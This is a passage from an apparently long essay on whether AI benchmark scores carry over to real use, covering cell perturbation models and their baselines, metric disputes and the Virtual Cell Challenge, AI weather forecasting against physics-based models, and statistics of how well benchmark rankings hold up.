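where *y* is expression on a log scale. Suppose that a gene's expression is 3.0 in untreated cells, 4.0 when gene A is off and 3.5 when gene B is off. Switching off A shifts it by 1.0 and switching off B shifts it by 0.5, so the baseline predicts a shift of 1.5 for both together, to 4.5. On a base-2 scale, that means one perturbation doubles the gene's activity, the other multiplies it by 1.4, and the two together multiply it by 2.8.

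This forecast uses no data from double perturbations and can't predict an *interaction*, where the combined effect differs from the sum. If the real shift were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the two perturbations would partly cancel out, which biologists call buffering. If it were 2.2, they would strengthen each other.

### Seven models that did not beat the baselines

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other neural networks (GEARS and CPA) in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. Three of the foundation models were not designed to predict perturbation effects, so the researchers added a linear step that turned those models' output into gene expression.

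The test of double perturbations used a leukaemia cell line in which a laboratory had raised the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62. The group repeated this with five random splits and measured error as the distance between predicted and real expression, √Σ(*ŷ* − *y*)², over the 1,000 most active genes.

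All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. The overall result was the same with Pearson delta and with other selections of genes.

The models could have improved on the additive baseline by predicting interactions, which it can't do, but none was better at finding them than "no change". Using the full data, the group found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed gene pair and a measured gene, or about 4%. The "no change" forecast can find interactions because it differs from the additive one wherever the single perturbations had an effect. If the single effects add up to 1.5, a forecast of 0 counts as a prediction of buffering, which was much more common than strengthening. The models mostly predicted buffering too. For most genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT gave the same prediction whichever genes the laboratory had perturbed.

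For single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used three more datasets and two other baselines. One was the mean response in the training data. The other was a linear model,

**Y** ≈ **GWP**ᵀ + **b**

where **Y** holds the expression of every measured gene under every perturbation. **G** describes each measured gene with ten numbers, **P** describes each perturbation with ten numbers, **W** holds the fitted weights, and **b** is the mean response. None of the deep-learning models in this test consistently beat either baseline. (The group left out CPA, which is not built for unseen genes, and scFoundation, because the data lacked most of the genes it needs.)

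The group then put the gene descriptions that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of cells into the linear model. This model performed at least as well as scGPT itself, but not consistently better than a linear model that used only the training data. Only a linear model whose **P** came from perturbations of a different cell line beat all the other methods, so data from perturbation experiments helped more than data from millions of unperturbed cells.

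To make the comparison fair, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to review their code. When a fix from CPA's developers made that model's results worse, the team kept the original version. Their four datasets came from only two cell lines, however, so they couldn't rule out better results elsewhere. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning models. They work at Pfizer, a company that might use such a model.

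A published ranking of scGPT, GEARS and CPA could have been correct, and a laboratory that chose the top model would still have got worse predictions for pairs of genes than by adding the effects of each gene alone.

### Were the metrics at fault?

*PerturBench* (2024) objected that several studies critical of these models, including an early version of the one by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, relied only on mean squared error. The published version of that study also used Pearson delta, which weakens the objection, but a better one applies to both metrics.

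Suppose a perturbation shifts 10 out of 1,000 genes by 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A model predicts a shift of 0.8 for those ten and is off by 0.15 on each of the others. Its mean squared error is (10 × 0.04 + 990 × 0.0225)/1,000 = 0.023. Predicting no change for any gene gives a lower error, 10 × 1/1,000 = 0.010, even though the model found all ten affected genes. On those ten genes alone, the model's error is 0.04, compared with 1.0 for predicting no change.

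Ordinary error rewards predictions close to the average. *Diversity by Design* (2025) proposes an error measure that gives more weight to the genes a perturbation affects, and training on it improved performance.

A longer reply, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, tested the metrics. A useful metric should clearly separate an uninformative prediction from a positive control, a near-ideal prediction built from real data on the same perturbation. Across 14 datasets and 13 metrics, mean squared error and Pearson delta often failed to separate the two, while weighted and rank-based metrics consistently did. On the metrics that passed this test, deep-learning models beat the mean, "no change" and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

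The alternative metrics also have faults. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze point out that metrics that count only the most affected genes leave out errors on the rest. In the example with ten affected genes, a model that predicted a shift of 1.0 for every gene would have no error on those ten, but it would falsely predict a shift in the other 990. Palla adds that weights and reference averages depend on which perturbations a dataset contains, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare. Biologists also usually want to know what a cell will do, not only how its response to one perturbation differs from its responses to others.

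The two sides' results are compatible, because a model can contain information about which genes a perturbation affects and still predict overall expression less accurately than an average. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on unseen cell lines, donors and studies. Complex models did not consistently beat linear baselines on broad trends, and rankings varied markedly with the metric used. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open and recommends choosing metrics to suit the intended use.

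### A newer model that beats the average

Google DeepMind released CellGemma on 1 December 2026. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on more than 564 million cell profiles. CellGemma starts from the average response, a baseline that its predecessors struggled to beat, and predicts how a given response will deviate from it.

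The group compared it with eight other methods in 32 settings. It recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best published model of similarly broad scope. The table shows correlations between predicted and real changes for some of the genetic tests:

| Test | Average response | scGPT | GEARS | CellGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen gene, K562 cells | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
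| Unseen gene, RPE1 cells | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Unseen gene, 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Pair of genes, both seen | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Pair of genes, neither seen | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

CellGemma beat the average in all 32 settings. scGPT and GEARS fell below it in every genetic test, which agrees with the 2025 criticism. These are the developer's own results, and the comparison omits the additive baseline, which is the hardest to beat when a model has seen both genes of a pair. CellGemma's lead varies from 0.21 on such pairs to 0.04 on RPE1 cells.

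### How entrants raised their scores in the Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, set up an annual contest so that everyone would use the same test. For the 2025 contest, the institute measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells under 300 perturbations, each turning down one gene. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), entrants could train on 150 of the perturbations, the public leaderboard used 50, and the final test used the other 100. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

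Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Perturbation discrimination score (PDS) | Whether each prediction is closer to its own real result than to the results of other perturbations |
| Differential expression score (DES) | Whether the model identifies the genes that went up or down |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | How far predictions are from measured expression, over all genes |

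Almost every model did worse than the baseline on MAE. The rules didn't penalize this, so teams could ignore MAE and concentrate on the other two metrics.

That mattered because entrants could raise PDS by multiplying their predictions. In an example with two genes, perturbation A shifts them by (2, 1), perturbation B shifts them by (0.1, −0.1), and a model predicts (0.4, 0.2) for A. The prediction has the right direction but is too small. Adding up the differences for both genes puts it 2.4 from A's real result and only 0.6 from B's, so it counts as a poor match. Multiplying it by 20 gives (8, 4), which is 9 from A and 12 from B, so it now matches A. But the average error per gene rises from 1.2 to 4.5, three times the error of predicting no change.

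The third-placed team, Outlier, had published an analysis of this effect and chose its scaling factor to suit PDS. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, gmdbioinformatics's account of the contest, reports that other simple transformations, such as adding variance or taking logarithms, raised scores even on random data. LaPierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* notes that leading entries had names like "Leaderboard Hacker". Arc argues that scaling alone couldn't win, because a team still needed real biological signal to do well on DES.

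The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined deep learning with statistics. The team had found that AI alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on DES and MAE, so it gave its model each gene's average expression and how often that gene had changed in the training data.

During the contest, Arc added a Generalist Prize for the best average rank over seven metrics, limited to the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original three. Altos Labs won, although it had not been in the top three on the main leaderboard. Mean Predictors, a team from the company Turbine, came third in this ranking, according to Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026). Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* describes its entry as a regression model.

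### Unfamiliar cells in 2026

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains two main changes. Final scores now combine six metrics, because a narrow score had encouraged teams to optimise for the metric and neglect the biology. Entrants also had to predict responses in cell lines for which Arc gave them only unperturbed cells, with three lines for the public leaderboard and three others for the final test. This task is closer to what biologists need, because many important cells, such as rare types or diseased cells that won't grow in a dish, are hard or impossible to perturb directly.

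Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition with the help of its own collection of perturbation experiments (Illumina, 2026). DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives Illumina's score as 0.4399, well ahead of the 0.3348 scored by FlowState, a team of two independent researchers who used only public data. The next five teams were all within 0.02 of FlowState.

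The top five teams all started from the measured effects of perturbations in other cells and adjusted them to the new ones. They could usually do this because data from two other cell lines included 298 of the 300 target genes. Even the third-placed team, which had its own foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, corrected the model's output with existing experimental data. A year earlier, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found that the same approach worked best, using a much simpler model.

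DeepTech also reports Arc's analysis of the leading models' errors. When a laboratory turns down the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55. The top ten models on the public leaderboard predicted responses with similarities of 0.77 to 0.89, so they had learned what cells have in common better than what makes each type different. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

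The models also predicted too many changes. A perturbation typically changed 22 to 44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. Even if those 500 included every gene that changed, more than 90% would be false alarms. A biologist following up individual genes might therefore prefer a model with a lower score, such as the third-placed team's, which predicted about 130.

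Across 638 teams, scores on the public leaderboard correlated strongly with scores on the final cell lines, but the order shifted more among the top 20. FlowState, for example, rose from fifth to second. Because the top teams' scores were so close, technical choices could also change their ranking. Arc found that using a different method to turn the same average prediction into individual cells could move a score by 0.004, twice the gap between third and fourth place.

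### What a laboratory would need

A laboratory that can afford to test only 20 of 15,000 drugs needs the best candidates at the top of the model's list. The model's average accuracy over all 15,000 matters much less. The laboratory also needs predictions for its particular cells, where the contest entries were weakest.

Gene expression may also be the wrong outcome to predict. Turbine, which has a commercial interest in the question, argues that RNA is only a "fingerprint" of a cell's state and that developers should test models on the final application. Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze similarly suggest predicting outcomes such as how fast cells multiply or whether immune cells become exhausted.

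A few studies have tested predictions in living cells. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, October 2025) announced C2S-Scale, a model Google developed with Yale University. Particle.news' *Google and Yale Release 27B-Parameter Cell AI* reports that the model screened more than 4,000 drugs. It predicted that one of them, silmitasertib, would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only when a little interferon, an immune signal, was present. Experiments in human cells confirmed this.

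Yet C2S-Scale scored below the average response in 26 of the 32 settings in CellGemma's benchmark. It may be better at this kind of question than at most others, or the silmitasertib prediction may have been lucky. One confirmed drug isn't enough to tell which, because the answer depends on how many of the model's other predictions would have failed.

The test of CellGemma was larger. Wang and colleagues wanted to help CAR T cells, which are immune cells engineered to attack cells that carry a chosen marker. Some thyroid tumours carry too little of one such marker, GPNMB, so the group used CellGemma to search for drugs or gene changes that would increase it. Ortiz (2026) reports in *New Google open model speeds cancer research* that the search ran over a million simulations, covering nearly 20,000 genes and 15,000 drugs.

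The group then tested some of the suggestions in the laboratory, using only perturbations absent from the model's training and benchmark data. Some compounds increased GPNMB and helped the CAR T cells kill tumour cells, though the effects varied between cell lines. Wang and colleagues call this a proof of concept. To show that CellGemma is the best model for this task, a laboratory would also have to test the drugs that rival models and simple baselines ranked highest.

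## Weather models, whose test scores largely carried over to use

Weather forecasts are easier to check than a cell model's predictions, because a forecaster only has to wait for the weather, while a laboratory has to run a new experiment. AI weather models also did well on their first benchmarks, and most of that success has held up in daily forecasting.

A physics-based forecast starts from an *analysis*, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines recent observations with an earlier short-range forecast. A supercomputer then uses equations for the movement of air and heat to calculate how that state will change. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long been the best such system by standard measures. ECMWF runs it both as a single detailed forecast, HRES, and as an *ensemble* of about 50 forecasts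 that start from slightly different states. The spread between the ensemble's forecasts shows how uncertain the forecast is.

AI models replace the equations with patterns learned from past weather. Most train on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1940. One model, GraphCast, takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago at about a million grid points and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as input for the next, and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

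### Scores on past weather

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) set up a common test because researchers had been using different data and measures. The early AI models used coarse grids, and for two years their forecasts were mostly far less accurate than physics-based ones. The breakthrough came in 2022 with Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* and Google DeepMind's GraphCast.

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, trained their model on the weather of 1979 to 2017 and tested it on later years. Their main metric was the root mean square error (RMSE),

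RMSE = √(average of (forecast − truth)²)

averaged over the globe. They compared GraphCast with HRES on 69 quantities, such as wind speed at a given height, at 20 times up to ten days ahead. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of these 1,380 targets. Most of its losses were in the stratosphere, and without the two highest levels it won significantly on 99.7% of the rest. It also beat Pangu-Weather on 99.2% of the 252 targets that Pangu-Weather's developers had reported.

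The group also had to make sure GraphCast did not start with later observations than HRES did. ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours afterward, while HRES's uses only three hours of later data. Lam and colleagues therefore started GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 also uses only three hours of later data.

*WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) compared the new models in one benchmark, using the weather of 2020. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which had built some of the models, but three were from ECMWF. The group used measures that were already standard at weather services, and chose not to name an overall winner, arguing that no set of metrics can fully describe a good forecast.

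One possible weakness was that most of the AI forecasts started from ERA5, which is not available in time for a live forecast. Rasp and colleagues therefore included versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that started from ECMWF's operational analysis. Their scores were very similar to those of the versions that started from ERA5.

### Running the models every day

Shortly before WeatherBench 2 appeared, ECMWF tested Pangu-Weather itself. *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (Ben Bouallègue, Clare and colleagues, 2023) compared it with the IFS over the summer of 2022 and the following winter, starting both from the same analysis. In winter, Pangu-Weather's RMSE beyond three days was about as low as the IFS's. Checks against thermometers at European weather stations gave similar results, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of ECMWF's own data. But its forecasts drifted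 steadily too warm or too cold the further ahead they went, much more than the IFS's did.

ECMWF then built its own AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and put it into operation on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. On 1 July, ECMWF added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts, for which ECMWF (2025) also reported gains of up to 20%.

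By spring 2026 there was about a year of operational results. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS had errors 5 to 15% lower than the IFS for most variables up to 15 days ahead, and its rain forecasts were as good as IFS forecasts made up to a day later. AIFS did this well even though the IFS had just had its largest improvement in over a decade. In earlier tests on past weather, GraphCast had beaten HRES by 7 to 14% on one standard measure of air pressure patterns. The models and measures differ, but the gains in use were about as large as the early tests had suggested.

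Hurricane forecasters have had similar results. The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). In preliminary figures for 2026 up to early September, the model's predicted storm tracks were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model, and up to 30% more accurate than the Center's own forecasts five days ahead (Lowry, 2026, *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*).

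In October, Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida panhandle. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that the European and American physics-based ensembles had predicted a landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late. Three days before landfall, DeepMind's model predicted the time to within a few hours. The European and American AI ensembles were the next most accurate, and did much better than their physics-based counterparts. One storm is too little evidence to rank the AI models, but their lead over the physics-based ensembles fits the results for the whole season.

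However, AI has not replaced the IFS. AIFS works on a 31 km grid and the IFS on a 9 km one, so ECMWF still needs the IFS for fine detail. AIFS also starts from the same analysis as the IFS, and producing that analysis requires a physics-based model. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) described a real-time trial of an AI system that forecasts directly from observations. Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that in December, ECMWF introduced experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead.

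### Why the scores carried over

Weather models' test scores largely carried over to use mainly because the test task is almost the same as the real one. In WeatherBench 2, models predict temperature, wind and pressure over the coming days from the current state of the atmosphere, and weather services need the same predictions. The largest difference was the starting data, and researchers could measure its effect directly. Assuming that scores would predict real performance was therefore much less risky than it is for a chat model or a robot.

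Forecasts can also be checked against new observations every day. A developer could, deliberately or not, tune a model to the weather of 2020, but not to weather that hasn't happened yet. If the early scores had come from memorised weather, ECMWF would have noticed within weeks of running the models on live data.

AI weather models also had to beat a strong baseline, the forecasts that weather services already relied on, and until 2022 they visibly failed to. A developer could hardly leave one of those forecasts, HRES, out of a comparison, as a cell model's developer could with the simple average. Rasp and colleagues also included a baseline that simply gives the usual weather for the time of year.

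Finally, meteorologists had spent decades agreeing on how to score a forecast and learning where each measure fails. For example, ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization use a score for rain based on whether a forecast correctly predicts dry, light or heavy conditions, because average error favours unrealistically smooth forecasts.

This evidence supports conclusions about AI weather models as a group more strongly than it supports a ranking of them. GraphCast's own developers ran the test in which it beat Pangu-Weather on nearly every measure, and the AI model that ECMWF put into operation was neither of these.

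### What squared error rewards

Even an agreed measure can give a better score to a forecast that misses heavy rain. Suppose that 20 mm of rain will fall at either town A or town B, with equal chance, and none at the other. A blurred forecast of 10 mm for both towns is wrong by 10 mm at each, so its mean squared error is 100. A forecast of 20 mm for one town and none for the other is right half the time and wrong by 20 mm at both towns the other half, so its mean squared error averages 200. The blurred forecast scores better even though it never predicts 20 mm at either town.

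The same thing happens whenever the outcome is uncertain. If *Y* is the outcome and *f* the forecast, the expected squared error is

E(*f* − *Y*)² = Var(*Y*) + (*f* − E*Y*)²

which is lowest when *f* is the average of all the possible outcomes. A model that trains to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast averages. In the example, blurring cuts the RMSE from 14.1 to 10, or by 29%, without adding any knowledge of the weather.

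That is more than GraphCast's lead of 7 to 14%, so Lam and colleagues checked whether blurring explained the lead. They smoothed the GraphCast and HRES forecasts, each by the amount that minimized its error. GraphCast still beat HRES on 88.0% of the targets, down from 90.3%, so very little of its advantage came from blurring.

For rain, the choice of metric mattered much more. On the dry, light or heavy score in WeatherBench 2, HRES came first and the blurrier forecasts did worse. On RMSE, the order was reversed. (ERA5's rainfall data are not very reliable, and Rasp and colleagues advise caution with both results.)

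Hurricanes are hard for a model that blurs its forecasts, because their strength depends on steep changes in pressure over short distances. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather placed tropical cyclones about as accurately as the IFS but clearly underestimated their strength, probably in part because its grid was coarser. AIFS had the same fault in 2025. Its track forecasts were excellent, but according to Lowry its forecasts of hurricane intensity were worse than assuming typical values.

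In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that, in tests on the 2025 storms, cut AIFS's intensity error to a third of what it had been. The correction did not yet apply to the ensemble, which hurricane forecasters find more useful. DeepMind's hurricane model has about the same intensity error as the National Hurricane Center's forecasts, so not all AI weather models share AIFS's problem with intensity.

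An ensemble avoids both blurring and guessing. In the rain example, half its members would put the storm at A and half at B. Meteorologists score ensembles with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. Lower is better, and a single forecast's score is the size of its error.

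| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS | Does it show the storm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm at both towns | 100 | 10 mm | Never |
| 20 mm at one town | 200 | 10 mm | Yes, in the wrong place half the time |
| Ensemble: 50% chance of 20 mm at each | 100 (for its average) | 5 mm | Yes, as a probability |

For each town, the ensemble's members differ from the outcome by 10 mm on average and from each other by 10 mm on average. The score is the first average minus half the second, or 10 − 5 = 5 mm. The newer AI ensembles, some of which are trained directly on the CRPS, are therefore rewarded for keeping the storm in the forecast.

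### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Scores averaged over a whole year barely reflect how well a model forecasts the rare days when accuracy matters most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third model, FuXi, on record-breaking weather. They counted a record whenever a grid point on land was hotter, colder or windier than in the same calendar month of any year in the 1979–2017 data. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Many came from neighbouring points in the same heatwave or storm, so there were far fewer separate events.

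Over the whole year, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better. But HRES beat all three on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The reversal was largest for forecasts a few days ahead, when people are deciding whether to issue a warning. The AI models predicted too few records, and the further a record exceeded the old one, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can't extrapolate well beyond their training data, whereas the laws of physics also apply to weather that has never happened.

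Choosing cases by what happened can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. The group therefore also looked at cases where the forecasts exceeded the record, and counted false alarms as well as misses. HRES still performed better on both checks.

### The reply from probabilistic models

In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair. The three AI models were trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES forecasts one possible outcome.

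Suppose the record is 39°C and tomorrow will reach either 36°C or 40°C, with equal chance. A forecast of the average, 38°C, never predicts a record, while a single realistic forecast, of either 36°C or 40°C, does so half the time. Blurring can therefore explain why the AI models predicted too few records, but it doesn't by itself explain their larger errors. On days that reach 40°C, the average is always 2°C too low, while the single forecast is exactly right half the time and 4°C too low the other half, for an RMSE of 2.8°C. HRES had the smaller error on record days, so it must have either had predictive information that the AI models lacked or tended to predict higher temperatures on such days.

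Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with other ensembles. They tested two AI ensembles that originated at Google DeepMind, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the IFS ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also included a version of the IFS with a standard statistical correction, which is closer to what weather services publish.

| Ensemble | Reduction in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
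|---|---|---|
| IFS | Baseline | 39–45% |
| IFS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Heat records happened 48% more often than the probabilities in the IFS ensemble's forecasts three days ahead implied, while the AI ensembles' probabilities were close to the real frequency. The corrected IFS missed few records, but partly because it predicted too many. Even 12 hours ahead, every member of the IFS ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London on 19 July 2022, when the temperature broke the local record.

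Probabilistic AI models did not struggle with record heat in 2022, although Zhang and colleagues had expected that they, too, would have trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues don't rule out a problem with extrapolation, but any such problem was too small to make the AI ensembles perform worse than the physics-based one.

Even this result depends partly on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the starting states of HRES, which contained 795,818 heat records in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the same forecasts against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had a better Brier score for records than either AI model three days ahead, though not at three and a half days. AI models learn the biases of the dataset they train on, and these two had trained on HRES data.

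To settle the question, the group checked the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the IFS ensemble's at three days and 19% better at three and a half days. WeatherGen's score was 7% and 16% better than the ensemble's. These leads are smaller than the original ones, but neither AI model had trained directly on the station readings.

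The reply covers only heat in a single year, so it doesn't challenge the results for cold and wind records. Extreme rain and tropical cyclones may be too rare to analyze with the same kind of statistics. Case studies of single events are also inconclusive. AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, as Zhang and colleagues note, but did worse than HRES on the Pacific Northwest heatwave a few months later.

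## When benchmark rankings carry over, and when they do not

| Kind of model | What early tests measured | What use required | Did scores fall? | Did the order change? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision models | Single answers to short questions | Chains of decisions, sorted lists, usable probabilities | Yes, in chains of decisions | Yes, between jobs and between metrics | Different tasks, and leaders of nearly equal ability |
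| Chat models | Which of two answers a visitor preferred | Correct answers that suit the buyer | No comparable scores | Yes, after controls for style | Pleasing style, many private variants |
| Coding agents | Whether code passes hidden tests | Code that maintainers accept | Yes, by about 24 points | Perhaps | Tests ignore code quality |
| Robot control models | Success in familiar simulated scenes | New scenes and other robots | Yes, steeply | Little when scenes changed, a lot between robots | Test scenes were also training scenes |
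| World models | Realistic video | Predictions a robot can act on | No comparable scores | Yes | Realism is a different ability |
| Cell models | Closeness to measured gene activity | Effects of one perturbation in unfamiliar cells | Yes, on stricter metrics | Yes, between metrics | Missing baselines, metrics that reward averages |
| Weather models | Forecasts of past weather | Forecasts of coming weather | Hardly | AI kept its lead, except on some extremes | Test and use are nearly the same task |

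No row shows only a level gap. Coding agents come closest, because the changes in their ranking were too uncertain to count as a finding. Robot control models also kept most of their ranking when testers altered the simulated scenes, although every model did worse. In both cases, a buyer who trusted the ranking but expected lower scores would have made few mistakes.

Models with large benchmark leads usually stayed ahead in real use. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet both on tests and in maintainers' judgments. But the robot model π0 led π0-FAST by almost nine points in LIBERO's familiar scenes and trailed it in three tests with more varied scenes. Where the order changed, real use often required something the benchmark had not tested, such as recovering from a failed action.

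### The case for trusting the order

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who published a book on benchmarks in 2026, argues that a ranking can be sound even when the scores behind it are not. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks broken but fixable and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning".

A new set of questions may simply be harder for every model by about the same amount, which produces only a level gap.

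The best-known evidence that rankings can carry over comes from ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested dozens of existing models on new images, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models ranked almost as before. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. This was surprising because researchers had been tuning models against the old test for years. If the newer models had only learned the quirks of that test, their lead would have shrunk on the new images.

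However, the re-test shows only how well rankings carry over to new images for the same task, and a buyer usually has a different task. Nearly all the models had also learned from the same training images, so none was much better prepared than the others. Developers of language models and decision models choose their own training data, so some of their models may be better prepared for a benchmark than others.

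Rankings can also stay much the same when the judge changes, even if the scores differ. For *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific agents, three AI judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order (Kendall's *W* was 0.955) but scored them differently. Two of the nine models reached 8 on the grading scale with two of the judges, but none did with the third. A buyer could therefore rely more on the order than on a claim that the best model is good enough, though the three AI judges may share biases that affect the order too.

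*RehearsalBench* (2026) comes closer to real use. It tests how well language models predict the effects of changing a company. The researchers ranked 12 models on the benchmark and on forecasting real changes, and the rank correlation was 0.92. The benchmark ranking identified the better forecaster in 89% of pairs, and the top five models were the same in both rankings. Sonnet fell from second on the benchmark to fifth on the real changes, but the models in fourth to eighth place had very similar scores on the real changes.

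Most new categories lack this kind of evidence, though it is not conclusive. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92, and a separate test left some doubt about whether the models differed at all in how well they could forecast the real changes (*p* = 0.07).

### Scores that rise and fall together

Rankings might carry over because many benchmarks partly measure the same thing. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on the same 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

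Statisticians summarise such a pattern with the *first component*, the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. In Zhu's data, it accounted for 79.4%. The shared ability that may explain the pattern is called a *general factor*, a term from intelligence testing.

If every pair among *k* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component captures

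(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

of the variation. For 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.79, that is 81%, close to Zhu's result. The formula also makes it easier to compare studies of different sizes:

| Study | Benchmarks | First component | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5, general | 90% | 0.88 |
| *One Capability or Many?* | 12, general and economic | 79.4% | 0.78 |
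| *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* | 12, physical AI | 55.2% | 0.51 |

The 90% figure in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) comes from only 19 models. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports a weaker general factor in physical AI, a newer field. Models that did well on general tests also tended to do well on the physical ones, but general capability explained only about half of the agreement between the physical benchmarks.

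A general factor makes it possible to predict scores on tests that nobody has run. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents a method that predicts a model's other scores from its results on five benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. In a related experiment, the predictions correctly ordered 92.1% of pairs whose true scores were at least five points apart, but were less reliable for near-ties.

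Zhu tested whether the same holds for *economic benchmarks*, which imitate paid professional work and multi-step tool use. Zhu hid each of four such benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from those on the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and a three-factor summary explained 81%.

That is a good result for predicting one benchmark from others. But all 12 sets of scores came from the same leaderboard, whose operator ran every model in a single harness. Zhu points out that the analysis does not show whether the scores predict performance on real professional tasks.

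### New models that are close together

Much of the general factor reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. A ranking that mixes old and new models can look reliable mainly because newer models are better at nearly everything. Decision models all appeared within about three months, so this trend does little to help buyers choose among them.

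A ranking also becomes less reliable when the models are similar, even if the tests are just as good. Suppose that a score is the sum of a model's general ability and a part specific to the test, and that the specific part has a standard deviation of 3 points. If general ability has a standard deviation of *s* across the models, scores on two such tests have a correlation of

*r* = *s*² / (*s*² + 9)

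If both parts follow a normal distribution, the chance that the two tests rank two randomly chosen models in the same order is 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Spread of general ability, *s* | Correlation between tests | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.92 | 87% |
| 3 points | 0.50 | 67% |
| 1.5 points | 0.20 | 56% |

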